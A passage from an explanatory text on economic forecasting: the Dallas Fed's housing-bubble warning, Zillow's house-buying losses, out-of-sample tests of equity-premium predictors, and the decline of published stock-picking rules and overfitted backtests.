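The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas uses this test to monitor housing in 25 countries. On 29 March 2022 it published *Real-time market monitoring finds signs of brewing U.S. housing bubble*, by Coulter, Grossman, Phillips, Shi and a fifth author. Real house prices in the US had been above the test's threshold for more than five consecutive quarters through the third quarter of 2021. The price-to-income ratio had not crossed the threshold, perhaps because government payments during the pandemic had temporarily raised incomes.

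To allow for interest rates, rents and incomes, the researchers estimated how these had affected the price-to-rent ratio up to the end of 2019. They then tested the part of the later rise that this relationship did not explain, and found that it was also explosive. They described a result above the threshold as "95 percent confidence" of abnormal behaviour, which overstates the evidence. A random walk would exceed the threshold 5 per cent of the time, and the chance that a flagged market is a bubble also depends on how common bubbles are.

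Coulter and colleagues did not say when prices would fall or by how much, but they did not expect a correction to do as much damage as the 2007–09 crisis. In May 2022 one of them, Enrique Martínez-García, told Fortune that the market looked like a bubble (Lambert, 2022). By March 2023, economists at the bank expected only a modest correction, but they saw a risk of a more severe fall if interest rates rose more than expected (Lambert, 2023).

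The national index fell by about 5 per cent between June 2022 and January 2023, partly for seasonal reasons, and had passed its old peak by the summer of 2023. Prices have mostly risen more slowly since then. They rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to September 2026, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Reports Annual Gain in September 2026* (2026). Inflation was 3.7 per cent, and McBride (2026), in *Case-Shiller*, noted that real prices had declined for 16 months in a row. The index was roughly 13 per cent higher than at the time of the warning, but consumer prices had risen by about 17 per cent, so real prices were a few per cent lower.

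The warning was right if a bubble can end in years of slowly falling real prices, but so far it has been a false alarm if a bubble has to end in a crash. Coulter and colleagues did not say whether a slow decline would count, so the result doesn't show how good the test is. They were right that the correction would be milder than the last one, but a forecast of no change in real prices would have been off by only a few per cent.

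In more recent work at the bank, *Bubble thought* (2025), Martínez García and Pavlidis argued that surveys of expected price growth reveal exuberance more reliably than ratios of price to rent or income. Their measure flags a period from 2016 to 2018, although the 2022 warning had described the pandemic boom as the first abnormal behaviour since the early 2000s. Real prices kept rising for years after 2018, so an investor who had treated the 2016–2018 signal as a forecast of a fall would have lost money.

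### Zillow's bet on its own forecasts

From 2018 the property website Zillow risked money on its forecasts by buying houses directly from owners, repairing them, and trying to resell them within a few months. To make a profit, it had to predict what each house would sell for after the repairs. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it was closing the house-buying business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated.

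Zillow did not publish an average error for its price forecasts, but it did report how far its returns were from its target, which was to come within 2 per cent of breaking even on each house. It made 5.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. In the third quarter it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 houses it bought that quarter. Its house-buying division lost $881 million before tax for the year.

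Zillow lost money even though national prices were rising throughout. Monthly price growth slowed from about 2 per cent in early summer to less than 1 per cent in October. A forecaster who expected 2 per cent a month for five months, and got 1 per cent, would have overestimated the final price by about 5 per cent. That is close to the loss Zillow expected, which suggests that a forecasting error of ordinary size could have caused much of the loss.

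But other problems also raised the losses. In October Zillow had stopped buying houses because it lacked the workers to inspect and repair those it already had. Delays add to costs and lengthen the period over which a forecast has to hold. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's valuations to buy more houses. If so, part of the loss came from ignoring the forecasts.

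Sellers also choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow's valuations were right on average, with errors that had a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and owners who knew the true value of their houses accepted only offers above it. Zillow would then overpay by an average of 4 per cent on the houses it bought. Real owners are less sure of the true value, and some will accept a low offer for a quick sale, but a buyer can still lose money this way even if its valuations are right on average.

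Zillow's largest rival, Opendoor, bought more houses in the same quarter and did not report a comparable write-down, so the slowdown can't have been the only cause. Opendoor then lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply. Zillow's last forecasts, unlike its earlier ones, were too pessimistic. It sold its remaining houses faster and at better returns than it had projected.

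## Forecasting the return on the stock market: the tests by Goyal and Welch

Economists have proposed dozens of variables that might predict whether the stock market will return more than a safe asset over the next month or year. The finance professors Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch have spent two decades testing whether any of them work.

The quantity to forecast is the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. The usual model is a regression with one predictor:

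premium(t) = γ₀ + γ₁ × x(t − 1) + noise

Here x is something investors can observe before the period starts. The best-known choice is the dividend yield, the past year's dividends divided by the share price. When investors demand a higher return, they pay less for the same dividends, so a high yield should come before high returns and γ₁ should be positive.

Goyal and Welch test such regressions with repeated pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts, as Meese and Rogoff did for exchange rates. The benchmark forecast is the average of all premiums up to the date of the forecast, so the forecast version of R-squared, usually called the out-of-sample R-squared, is

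1 − (sum of the regression's squared errors) / (sum of the historical average's squared errors)

An invented example with five years of data shows how a predictor can fit well and still fail.

| Year | Dividend yield at the start, % | Premium, % | Regression's forecast | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −5 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | | |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | | |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | −12 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 17 | 13 | 7 |

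A regression on all five years has a slope of 3.2 and an in-sample R-squared of 0.37. But an investor at the start of year 4 had only three observations, which give a slope of 9. The yield had fallen to 2 per cent, so the regression forecast a return of −12 per cent, an error of 22 points. In year 5 the regression missed by 4 points and the average by 10. Over the two years, the regression's squared errors add up to 500 and the average's to 116, so the out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − 500/116, or −3.3.

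### Seventeen predictors up to 2005

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, applied this test to the best-known predictors. These included the ratios of dividends, earnings and book value to price, interest rates and the gaps between them, inflation, share volatility, new share issues, and corporate investment. The yearly data ran from as early as 1872 to 2005. In the main version of the test, forecasts began 20 years after each series started.

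Sixteen of the predictors were simple enough to compare directly in and out of sample. Only four were statistically significant in sample, even at the lenient 10 per cent level, and only one of those four beat the historical average out of sample. The table shows those four, plus two well-known ratios for comparison. The R-squared figures are percentages, which Welch and Goyal adjusted slightly downwards for the number of parameters.

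| Predictor | Data from | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends to price | 1872 | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Earnings to price | 1872 | 1.1 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Book value to price | 1921 | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
| Corporate investment to capital | 1947 | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
| Net share issues to market value | 1927 | 8.2 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
| Shares as a portion of all new corporate financing | 1927 | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |

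Welch and Goyal plotted the running difference between the squared errors of forecasts from the historical average return and those from each regression, to show when each predictor had worked. Many predictors owed their reputation to the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 in eleven months and then recovered most of the loss. Almost none had worked since. Welch and Goyal did not think the oil shock should simply be excluded, because a model that predicts a large fall is useful. But accurate forecasts over two or three consecutive years are closer to one success than to several.

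A regression on nearly all the predictors at once had an R-squared of 13.8 per cent in sample and −139 per cent out of sample, which is severe overfitting.

The seventeenth predictor is a good example of look-ahead bias. In 2001 Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson proposed cay, a measure of whether consumption is high relative to wealth and income. To calculate it, a researcher must estimate how the three normally move together. With coefficients estimated from the whole record, cay had an out-of-sample R-squared of 16.8 per cent, the best of any predictor. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients each year from data available at the time, the R-squared fell to −4.3 per cent.

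Goyal and Welch had more encouraging results when they forecast five years ahead. Forecasts based on corporate investment had an out-of-sample R-squared of 13 per cent. In 1997, the forecast for the total premium over 1998 to 2002 was about −1 per cent using corporate investment and 31 per cent using the historical average. The actual premium was −23 per cent. But the forecasts cover less than forty years, which contain only seven separate five-year periods.

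All of these are pseudo-out-of-sample tests. Welch and Goyal took their predictors from published papers and tested them largely on the data that had led researchers to publish them. This gave the predictors an advantage, which makes their failures more convincing, as in Meese and Rogoff's tests of exchange-rate models. In an earlier version of the paper, Goyal and Welch (2004) concluded more bluntly that none of the variables would have helped a real investor beat the average.

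### Twenty-nine more

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the tests with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published since the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine.

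A table in an earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, shows which variables still predicted stock returns in data up to 2020. Of the 46 old and new variables, 13 were significant in-sample at the 10 per cent level in at least one version of the test. Only five of those also had a positive out-of-sample R-squared in the same version: the Treasury-bill rate, corporate investment, growth in consumer spending, and two accounting measures, accruals and cash flow. Accruals, the part of reported profit that companies have not yet received in cash, did best, with an out-of-sample R-squared of 12 to 17 per cent on yearly data.

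By luck alone, four or five of 46 useless variables would be significant at that level. Thirteen is clearly more, but the variables were in the study because someone had already found them significant on much of the same data. The case for corporate investment is stronger, because Welch and Goyal had singled it out in their first study as promising but short of data, and fifteen years later its out-of-sample R-squared on quarterly data was 2.3 per cent. By contrast, cay had an in-sample R-squared of only 0.2 per cent on quarterly data, and the financing variable, which had been the only success on yearly data, had a negative out-of-sample R-squared in both yearly versions.

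*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, a later paper on how to invest without such forecasts, calls the poor performance of new variables all the more surprising because researchers had by then adopted Welch and Goyal's test. They knew which test their variables would have to pass and could look for ones that passed it.

### What a sensible investor would have ignored

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that nobody would have followed these regressions blindly. In the early 1930s, for instance, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the estimated slope had the wrong sign, so the regression forecast a negative premium. Campbell and Thompson therefore imposed two rules. If the slope has the opposite sign to the one theory implies, the investor sets it to zero. The investor also sets any negative forecast of the premium to zero, since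 people would not hold risky shares if they expected to earn less than on Treasury bills.

In the five-year example, the second rule changes the forecast for year 4 from −12 to 0. The errors become 10 and 4, and the out-of-sample R-squared rises from −3.3 to 0. The effect on real data was smaller, but Campbell and Thompson found that the rules never made the results worse and nearly always improved them. For yearly returns, four valuation ratios and three interest-rate variables each reached an out-of-sample R-squared of at least 2 per cent.

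They went further with the valuation ratios by taking the slope from theory as well. In a steady state, the return on shares equals the dividend yield plus the growth of dividends, and growth equals the share of profits that companies retain times the return they earn on it:

expected return = D/P + (1 − D/E) × ROE

D, E and P are dividends, earnings and price, and ROE is the return on equity. With a dividend yield of 2 per cent, half of profits retained and a real ROE of 7 per cent, the forecast return is 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 per cent after inflation. If the yield falls by one percentage point, so does the forecast. The formula fixes this slope at 1, so a short run of volatile returns cannot produce a slope of 9. Campbell and Thompson got better forecasts this way than from regressions.

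Welch and Goyal accepted that an investor could reasonably rule out negative forecasts, but found that the results depended heavily on this rule. With one version of the dividend yield, it replaced the forecast in 54 per cent of months. For another predictor, which compares the valuations of risky and safer shares, the result depended on 66 months between 1957 and 1963 when the rule replaced the regression's forecast. By their count, four or perhaps five predictors passed on monthly data with both rules applied, but all of them had a negative out-of-sample R-squared over the last thirty years.

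It is also unclear when forecasters would have adopted the rules. The ban on negative forecasts has a good justification that doesn't depend on the data, but economists proposed it for this purpose after the 1990s, when the regressions forecast negative premiums and share prices soared. Campbell himself published gloomy regression forecasts during that boom.

### What half a per cent is worth

Monthly share returns are so noisy that even a perfect model of expected returns would explain very little of their variation, so forecasts with an R-squared of half a per cent may still be useful. A better measure is how much an investor could earn from the forecasts.

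Suppose an investor puts a share of wealth w = (expected premium)/(γσ²) into stocks, where σ² is the variance of returns and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. Without forecasts, w is constant and the average premium earned is S²/γ, where S is the market's average premium divided by its standard deviation. With forecasts, the investor holds more stocks when the expected premium is high, and the average premium earned rises to about (S² + R²)/γ. Welch and Goyal take this rule, that the gain is roughly R²/γ, from Campbell and Thompson.

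From 1927 to 2005 the yearly premium averaged 6.04 per cent with a standard deviation of 19.17, so S² is about 0.8 per cent a month. For an investor with a γ of 3, an R-squared of 0.5 per cent raises the average premium earned from 0.28 to 0.44 per cent a month, or by about 2 percentage points a year. Half of this gain compensates for the risk of making larger bets, and the other half, about 1 percentage point a year, is more than many investors pay in fees.

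That calculation assumes the investor knows the true relationship. When Welch and Goyal simulated trading with the forecasts available at the time, the best predictors on monthly data were worth about 0.14 per cent a month after allowing for risk. Part of this gain came from holding more stocks in a period when stocks did well. One of the two best strategies borrowed to hold the permitted maximum of 150 per cent of wealth in shares in 59 per cent of months. Trading on the dividend yield lost 0.10 per cent a month, although the yield's out-of-sample R-squared was positive under Campbell and Thompson's rules.

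A version of cay gained 0.06 per cent a month. But statisticians publish its components one to two months late, and when Welch and Goyal delayed the trades by one month, the gain became a loss of 0.12 per cent.

### Whether a true predictor would pass

A deeper objection is that a variable with a real and stable effect could easily fail this test. Campbell and Thompson, in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their paper, found that such a variable is quite likely to do badly out of sample for a long time.

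The reason is that estimating the slope, which the historical average doesn't need, adds error to the forecast. With yearly data from 1927 to 2005 and forecasts starting after 20 years, the extra squared error averages 2.4 per cent of the variance. A predictor whose true R-squared is 2 per cent would therefore forecast worse, on average, than the historical average, even though the relationship is real and never changes.

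Cochrane (2006), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, reached the same conclusion under a stronger assumption, showing that the out-of-sample R-squared is poor even if every movement in the dividend yield comes from changes in expected returns. His own evidence for predictability is indirect. Dividend yields vary a great deal, and a high yield must be followed by either slow dividend growth or high returns, because otherwise the low price would make no sense. So if yields don't predict returns, they must predict dividend growth, and in the data they don't. Cochrane put the probability of so little dividend predictability at 1 to 2 per cent if returns were really unpredictable. The corresponding probability for the evidence from returns alone was about 20 per cent, too high to be convincing evidence of predictability.

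This test uses the data cleverly, but it is in-sample and relies on an upper limit for how slowly the dividend yield can revert to normal. It also doesn't help investors. Cochrane's most important practical conclusion, by his own account, was that timing the market with fitted regressions typically goes badly, even if all the variation in yields reflects expected returns. He disagrees with Welch and Goyal about whether expected returns vary, but much less about whether anyone could have profited from the variation.

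Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2004 that tests on the full sample and tests on withheld data raise false alarms about equally often, but that full-sample tests detect more of the real effects because they use all the data. Francis Diebold, who helped devise the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts, argued in 2015 that economists had come to rely on withheld data too much. Splitting the sample throws away information and doesn't stop researchers from searching for models that happen to pass. They can also search over the date of the split. In Welch and Goyal's data, the gap between long and short interest rates forecast five-year returns better than the historical average did if the forecasts began in 1965, but worse if they began in 1947.

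Welch and Goyal use the out-of-sample test to check predictors that have already passed in-sample, and the test is not so weak for these predictors. If the relationship between book value and returns had been stable, and significant in-sample, it would have passed 67 per cent of the time. Failing the test is therefore moderate evidence against a stable relationship. If a useless predictor would nearly always fail, a failure reduces the odds that the relationship is stable to about a third of what they were.

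Their other answer is that the forecasts got worse over time. A regression that suffers only from too little data should forecast badly at first and improve as the data accumulate, but these regressions forecast well early and badly late. This is the stronger of the two answers, because a shortage of data can't explain that pattern. It suggests that the relationships changed or never existed. Diebold's point about searching is right in general, but it weakens a claim of success more than a finding of failure, because nobody suspects Welch and Goyal of looking for a test that some predictor would pass and then hiding it.

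### Campbell and Shiller's warning

John Campbell and Robert Shiller used one of these regressions to make a forecast in advance. They presented their work on valuation ratios to the Federal Reserve Board in December 1996 and published it early in 1998. Share prices were then very high relative to dividends and to ten-year average earnings. In the past such ratios had returned to normal mainly because prices fell, so their regressions implied that real share prices would fall substantially over the next ten years and that real returns would be close to zero.

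Ten years later the forecast had failed. From the end of 1996 to the end of 2006, the S&P 500 rose by about half after inflation, and with dividends it returned nearly 6 per cent a year in real terms. A forecast of the historical average, about 7 per cent, would have missed by little more than one percentage point. Campbell (2008) acknowledged in *Estimating the Equity Premium* that the strong returns of the late 1990s weakened the statistical evidence that returns were predictable.

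The fall came too late for the forecast. Adjusted for inflation, the index at its low in March 2009 was about a third below its level at the end of 1996, and by the end of 2025 it was more than four times its 1996 level. The regressions assumed that prices would return to their old relationship with dividends and earnings, but apart from a few months around the 2009 low, prices have mostly stayed well above the levels that relationship implies.

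The same method did very well over a later ten-year period. Campbell and Shiller updated their paper in 2001 with data to 2000, and the regressions produced even more pessimistic forecasts. In the ten years from the end of 1999, real share prices fell by about 40 per cent and investors lost about 3 per cent a year, dividends included. But Campbell and Shiller had backed away from the most extreme of the new forecasts. Campbell and Thompson quote them as writing, "We do not find this extreme forecast credible". Their reason was that valuations had moved so far outside anything in the record. The two ten-year periods also share seven years, so the earlier failure and the later success are not independent. An investor who left the market in 1996 would have missed three years of returns above 20 per cent before the decision proved right, and then only for a time.

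### Twelve months of data and hundreds of parameters

A negative out-of-sample R-squared can mean that returns are unpredictable. It can also mean, as Lazarus (2022) noted in a conference discussion of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, that returns are predictable but by a process too complicated or too changeable for a simple regression to find. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) took the second view in the paper itself. They argued that economists had been using too few parameters, and that models with more parameters than observations forecast better. Ordinary complexity penalties would rule out such models.

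Their method starts from a small set of standard predictors, G. A computer draws random weights w, calculates the weighted sum w′G for each month, multiplies it by a scale factor ψ, and takes the sine and cosine of the result. Each draw gives two new variables, so hundreds or thousands of draws turn a few predictors into a very long list of nonlinear combinations. The researcher then regresses returns on the whole list.

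*Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, a 2025 paper that follows the same procedure, uses 600 such variables and only the latest 12 months of returns, or 50 parameters for each observation. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit those 12 returns exactly, so the method adds a penalty that favours small coefficients. It averages the forecasts over several hundred random draws, invests in the market in proportion to the average, and repeats the process the next month. In an earlier summary of their work, Kelly and colleagues reported large out-of-sample gains over simpler models and attributed them mostly to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

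It would be remarkable, because 12 months of returns seldom include a recession to learn from. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offered a plainer explanation. With so many more parameters than observations, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 returns in the window. The weights depend on how similar the predictors were in each past month to what they are now. For two months whose predictors are a distance d apart, the random sines and cosines give a similarity of

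exp(−ψ²d²/2)

With ψ equal to 1, this is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. Interest rates and dividend yields drift slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The forecast therefore depends mainly on recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy that buys after the market has risen. When the predictors change sharply, every past month is dissimilar to the current one, the weights shrink, and the strategy invests less. Momentum strategies that invest less in turbulent times happen to have worked well in American data.

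Nagel tested this on artificial returns that tended to reverse, so that a rise made a fall more likely. A method that learned from its data should have discovered the reversals, but this one built the same momentum strategy as before and lost money. This is good evidence that the strategy comes from the method's design rather than from patterns in the 12 months of data. In a June 2025 draft, Nagel called the virtue of complexity an illusion.

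By August 2025 at least six papers had challenged the result, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2025), whose writer still thought Kelly and colleagues were more likely to be right. Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied at length that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or their findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, which is the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which is how freely the model can adapt once the penalty is applied. They also stress the limits on what any model can learn from a small sample.

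The distinction is fair, and it answers the complaint that 600 parameters must overfit 12 observations, because the forecast can only be a combination of 12 returns, however many variables the computer generates. But it also supports much of Nagel's argument, since a model with so little room to adapt must get most of its behaviour from its design. The theorem that complex models can forecast better may be correct without explaining why this model made money.

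Forecasts published from now on would not settle the matter by themselves. If Nagel is right, momentum would also do well in any decade when the complex model did. The complex model would therefore have to beat a simple momentum rule that cuts its bets when the predictors are volatile, as well as the historical average.

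## Backtests of stock-picking rules and what happened afterwards

Goyal and Welch tested predictors of the whole stock market, which has only one return a month. Rules for choosing between stocks are easier to test because there are thousands of returns to compare each month. Since the 1970s, finance journals have published more than 200 such rules, each with a backtest that looked good. Many years of data have accumulated since most of them were published, so researchers can check how well good backtests predict later returns.

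A typical rule ranks all stocks by some characteristic, such as the past year's return or the growth of the company's assets. The researcher buys the highest-ranking fifth and sells short the lowest-ranking fifth, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit from a fall in price. The rule's return is the top fifth's return minus the bottom fifth's, so movements of the whole market mostly cancel out. If the top fifth returns 1.2 per cent in a month and the bottom fifth 0.6 per cent, the rule returns 0.6 per cent.

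### The fate of 97 rules

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 rules from 80 studies and followed them to 2013. They split each rule's history at the end of the original study's data and again at publication.

| Period | Average length | Average return a month |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.58% |
| From the end of the sample to publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
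| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% |

A regression that compares each rule with its own earlier record gives slightly different falls from these simple averages, with returns 26 per cent lower after the sample ended and 58 per cent lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff used two dates to separate luck from imitation. Any part of a backtested return that came from luck should vanish as soon as the sample ends, but traders can copy a rule only once they have heard of it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 per cent fall as the most that luck can explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the rules from the journals.

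Such investors can make a correct forecast fail. Suppose a rule identifies a stock that costs 100 and will be worth 110 in a year. If readers of the study bid the price up to 107, the return over the year falls from 10 per cent to less than 3, even though the rule was right about the stock's value. A rule's poor record after publication is therefore weaker evidence against the original finding than a poor record before publication. Sornette's group avoided the problem of investors acting on its forecasts by sealing them.

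Traders appear to have acted on the published rules. After publication, trading increased in the stocks the rules picked out, and short sellers concentrated more on the lowest-ranked stocks. Returns fell less for rules that relied on stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. Returns on the published rules also began to rise and fall together, as they would if the same investors were using several of the rules.

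### Luck or traders

Some traders could have acted before the publication date, because working papers appeared online about a year before the journal versions. McLean and Pontiff therefore call 26 per cent an upper limit on the part due to luck. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) puts the standard error of that estimate at around 10 percentage points, so the part due to luck could be anywhere from nothing to 46 per cent.

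Trading also became much cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced returns even if nobody had read the studies. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing published and unpublished rules within the same month. By this comparison, returns fell by 31 per cent before publication and by a total of 53 per cent after it, so the fall attributed to publication was 22 percentage points instead of 32.

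A later experiment raises a harder problem for their explanation that returns fall because traders learn of the rules from journals. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer form about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory. For each published rule, they selected the ratios that were statistically significant over the same years. After those years, the published rules earned 53 per cent of their original return and the computer's ratios earned 51 per cent. Journals had never printed most of these ratios, so traders can't have learned of them there.

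This suggests that something besides the publication of particular papers reduced the returns, such as faster trading or investors running similar searches. But many of the best ratios measured things researchers had also written about, such as investment, share issues and inventories. Trading on published rules would have affected the returns from these ratios too, so the experiment weakens McLean and Pontiff's explanation without refuting it. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) adds that chance or changes in risk, trading costs or the sample can produce the same decline.

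The same experiment shows that blind searching can work when the data contain real patterns, as company accounts do. When Chen and colleagues searched 3,160 rules based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which have no such patterns, the winning rules earned about nothing afterwards. The quality of the data therefore mattered more than the number of rules tried.

The 36 published rules that their discoverers explained as a reward for risk lost about 71 per cent of their return after the sample period, while the others lost about 42 per cent. The difference is only marginally significant, but there is no sign that the explanations made these rules more durable. Keynes thought that a hypothesis deserves extra trust if there was already a reason to expect it, but some of the discoverers may have found the rule first and the reason second.

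Evidence from abroad favours the explanation that returns fall after publication because traders exploit the rules. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, followed 241 rules in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Rules that worked in American data only by luck should have earned nothing abroad, either before or after publication. Jacobs and Müller suggest that obstacles to trading protected the returns in other countries.

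### A more favourable count

In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen studied 153 rules in 93 countries and reported that 82.4 per cent replicated, a much more favourable result than the 35 per cent Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang had reported earlier.

Most of the gap comes from how the two teams counted. Using Jensen and colleagues' data and methods raised the figure from 35 to 55.6 per cent. Leaving out rules that the original studies never found significant raised it to 61.3, and adjusting each rule's return for its exposure to the market raised it to 82.4. The last adjustment is reasonable because a rule that buys safe stocks and sells risky ones will tend to lose money in a rising market, even if it chooses well within each group.

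But the 82.4 per cent includes the data on which researchers found the rules, so it is not a test of forecasting. In American data from after the original samples, 83.3 per cent of the rules that had been significant still made money, yet the average return, adjusted for the market, had fallen from 0.49 to 0.26 per cent a month. That is a fall of 47 per cent, close to what the less cheerful studies found. The two sides disagree much more about whether the patterns were ever real than about what an investor would have earned later. (Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar rules.)

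The evidence favours the view that the patterns were real. Chen and Zimmermann estimate that luck accounts for only 10 to 15 per cent of the returns in the original studies. They start from each rule's t-statistic, which is its average return divided by its standard error. Each t-statistic is the sum of a true part and noise with a variance of 1. If every rule were worthless, nearly all t-statistics would lie between −2 and 2, but more than a third of the published ones exceed 4. After allowing for the weak results that journals don't print, Chen and Zimmermann put the variance of the true part at about 9. Noise then makes up 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, of the total variance, so the estimate of each rule's true return is about a tenth lower than the published return.

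This estimate relies on assumptions about unpublished results, but the timing of the decline supports it. The average return was about 25 per cent lower three years after the samples ended, 40 per cent lower after five and 50 per cent lower after ten. If luck had inflated the original returns, the drop should have come within months. A decline over a decade looks more like a real change in the market, though we can't tell from the timing whether journal publication caused it. Chen and Zimmermann accept that their conclusion doesn't apply to forecasts of the whole market, where they think luck may explain most of the published successes.

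### After 2005

The more recent figures are discouraging for investors. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) followed about 200 published rules and separated the years up to 2005 from those since. They also repeated the calculation with only the largest 3,000 or so companies, because big investors can't easily trade the rest.

| Median return a month | All stocks | Without the smallest |
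|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| Since 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

A return of 0.07 per cent a month is less than 1 per cent a year before trading costs. Journals published many of these rules after 2005, so some of the later returns come from the same data that made the rules look good, yet the average return is still this low. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimate that returns fall by about 50 per cent after publication, by 72 per cent if only post-publication data from after 2005 are used, and by 93 per cent once trading costs are also deducted.

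Chen and Welch also applied the luck adjustment to the larger stocks since 2005. The variance of the t-statistics was 1.09, barely above the 1 that luck alone would produce, so only about 8 per cent of the variation between rules was real. They concluded that the best rule's return, measured at 0.66 per cent a month, was only 0.06 per cent after the adjustment. This estimate is a little too low, because the formula pulls every rule's return towards zero, even though two-thirds of the rules made money and luck alone would give about half. Pulling the returns towards their median of 0.07 per cent would leave the best rule with about 0.12 per cent a month. That is still very little, and to earn it an investor would have had to know in advance which rule would do best.

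### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Researchers who publish in journals must explain their rules to sceptical referees, but someone selling an investment strategy can try thousands of versions and show customers only the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proved in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce an impressive backtest, and noted that sellers and academics rarely report how many versions they tried.

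The usual measure of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns, both per year. The American stock market had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3 from 1927 to 2005. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years. The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 independent worthless strategies should have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 × 0.45, or 1.1, over five years.

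| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 5-year backtest | Best Sharpe ratio, 20-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

An investor who uses the winning strategy should expect a ratio of zero afterwards. One hundred attempts is not many, since a strategy with two settings and ten possible values for each has 100 versions. Similarities between these versions would make them count as fewer than 100 independent attempts, but a computer can easily try more.

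Combining strategies makes the problem worse. An equal mixture of the best three of the 100 would show a ratio of about 1.7 over five years, because mixing independent strategies reduces the measured risk without reducing the average return, which is due to luck. Quadrupling the length of the backtest, from five years to twenty, only halves the figures in the table.

### Strategies with a later record

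Quantopian, a company that let the public write and test trading programs on its website, could compare backtests with later performance. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 programs with at least six months of data from after their writers had finished them. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. Measures of risk, such as volatility, were more informative. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* reports that the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later period ran only from June 2015 to February 2016.

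The low figure is weak evidence of overfitting because that period is so short. Over eight months, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.2. Even if nobody had overfitted and the programs' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, five-year backtests would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in the later results. The study also found that the more backtests a program's writer had run, the further its later results fell short of its backtested ones, which is better evidence of overfitting.

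Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* describes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio was 73 per cent lower in live use than in the backtest.

Such a fall may have causes other than overfitting. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors between 2009 and 2025. Adjusted to the same level of risk, yearly returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower just after launch than just before it. Liu then compared each strategy with the average of others of the same type. On this comparison, a good backtest was almost useless for predicting later performance, and it had mostly reflected a good period for all strategies of that type.

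Performance fell over four percentage points more for strategies launched after their type had done unusually well than for those launched after it had done badly. A bank could cause this without overfitting, by launching each product when its recent past looks most attractive. The figures probably understate the problem, because the banks don't release the strategies they abandoned and Liu's returns leave out trading costs. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data but, according to the paper, has no financial interest in these strategies.

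### The M6 competition

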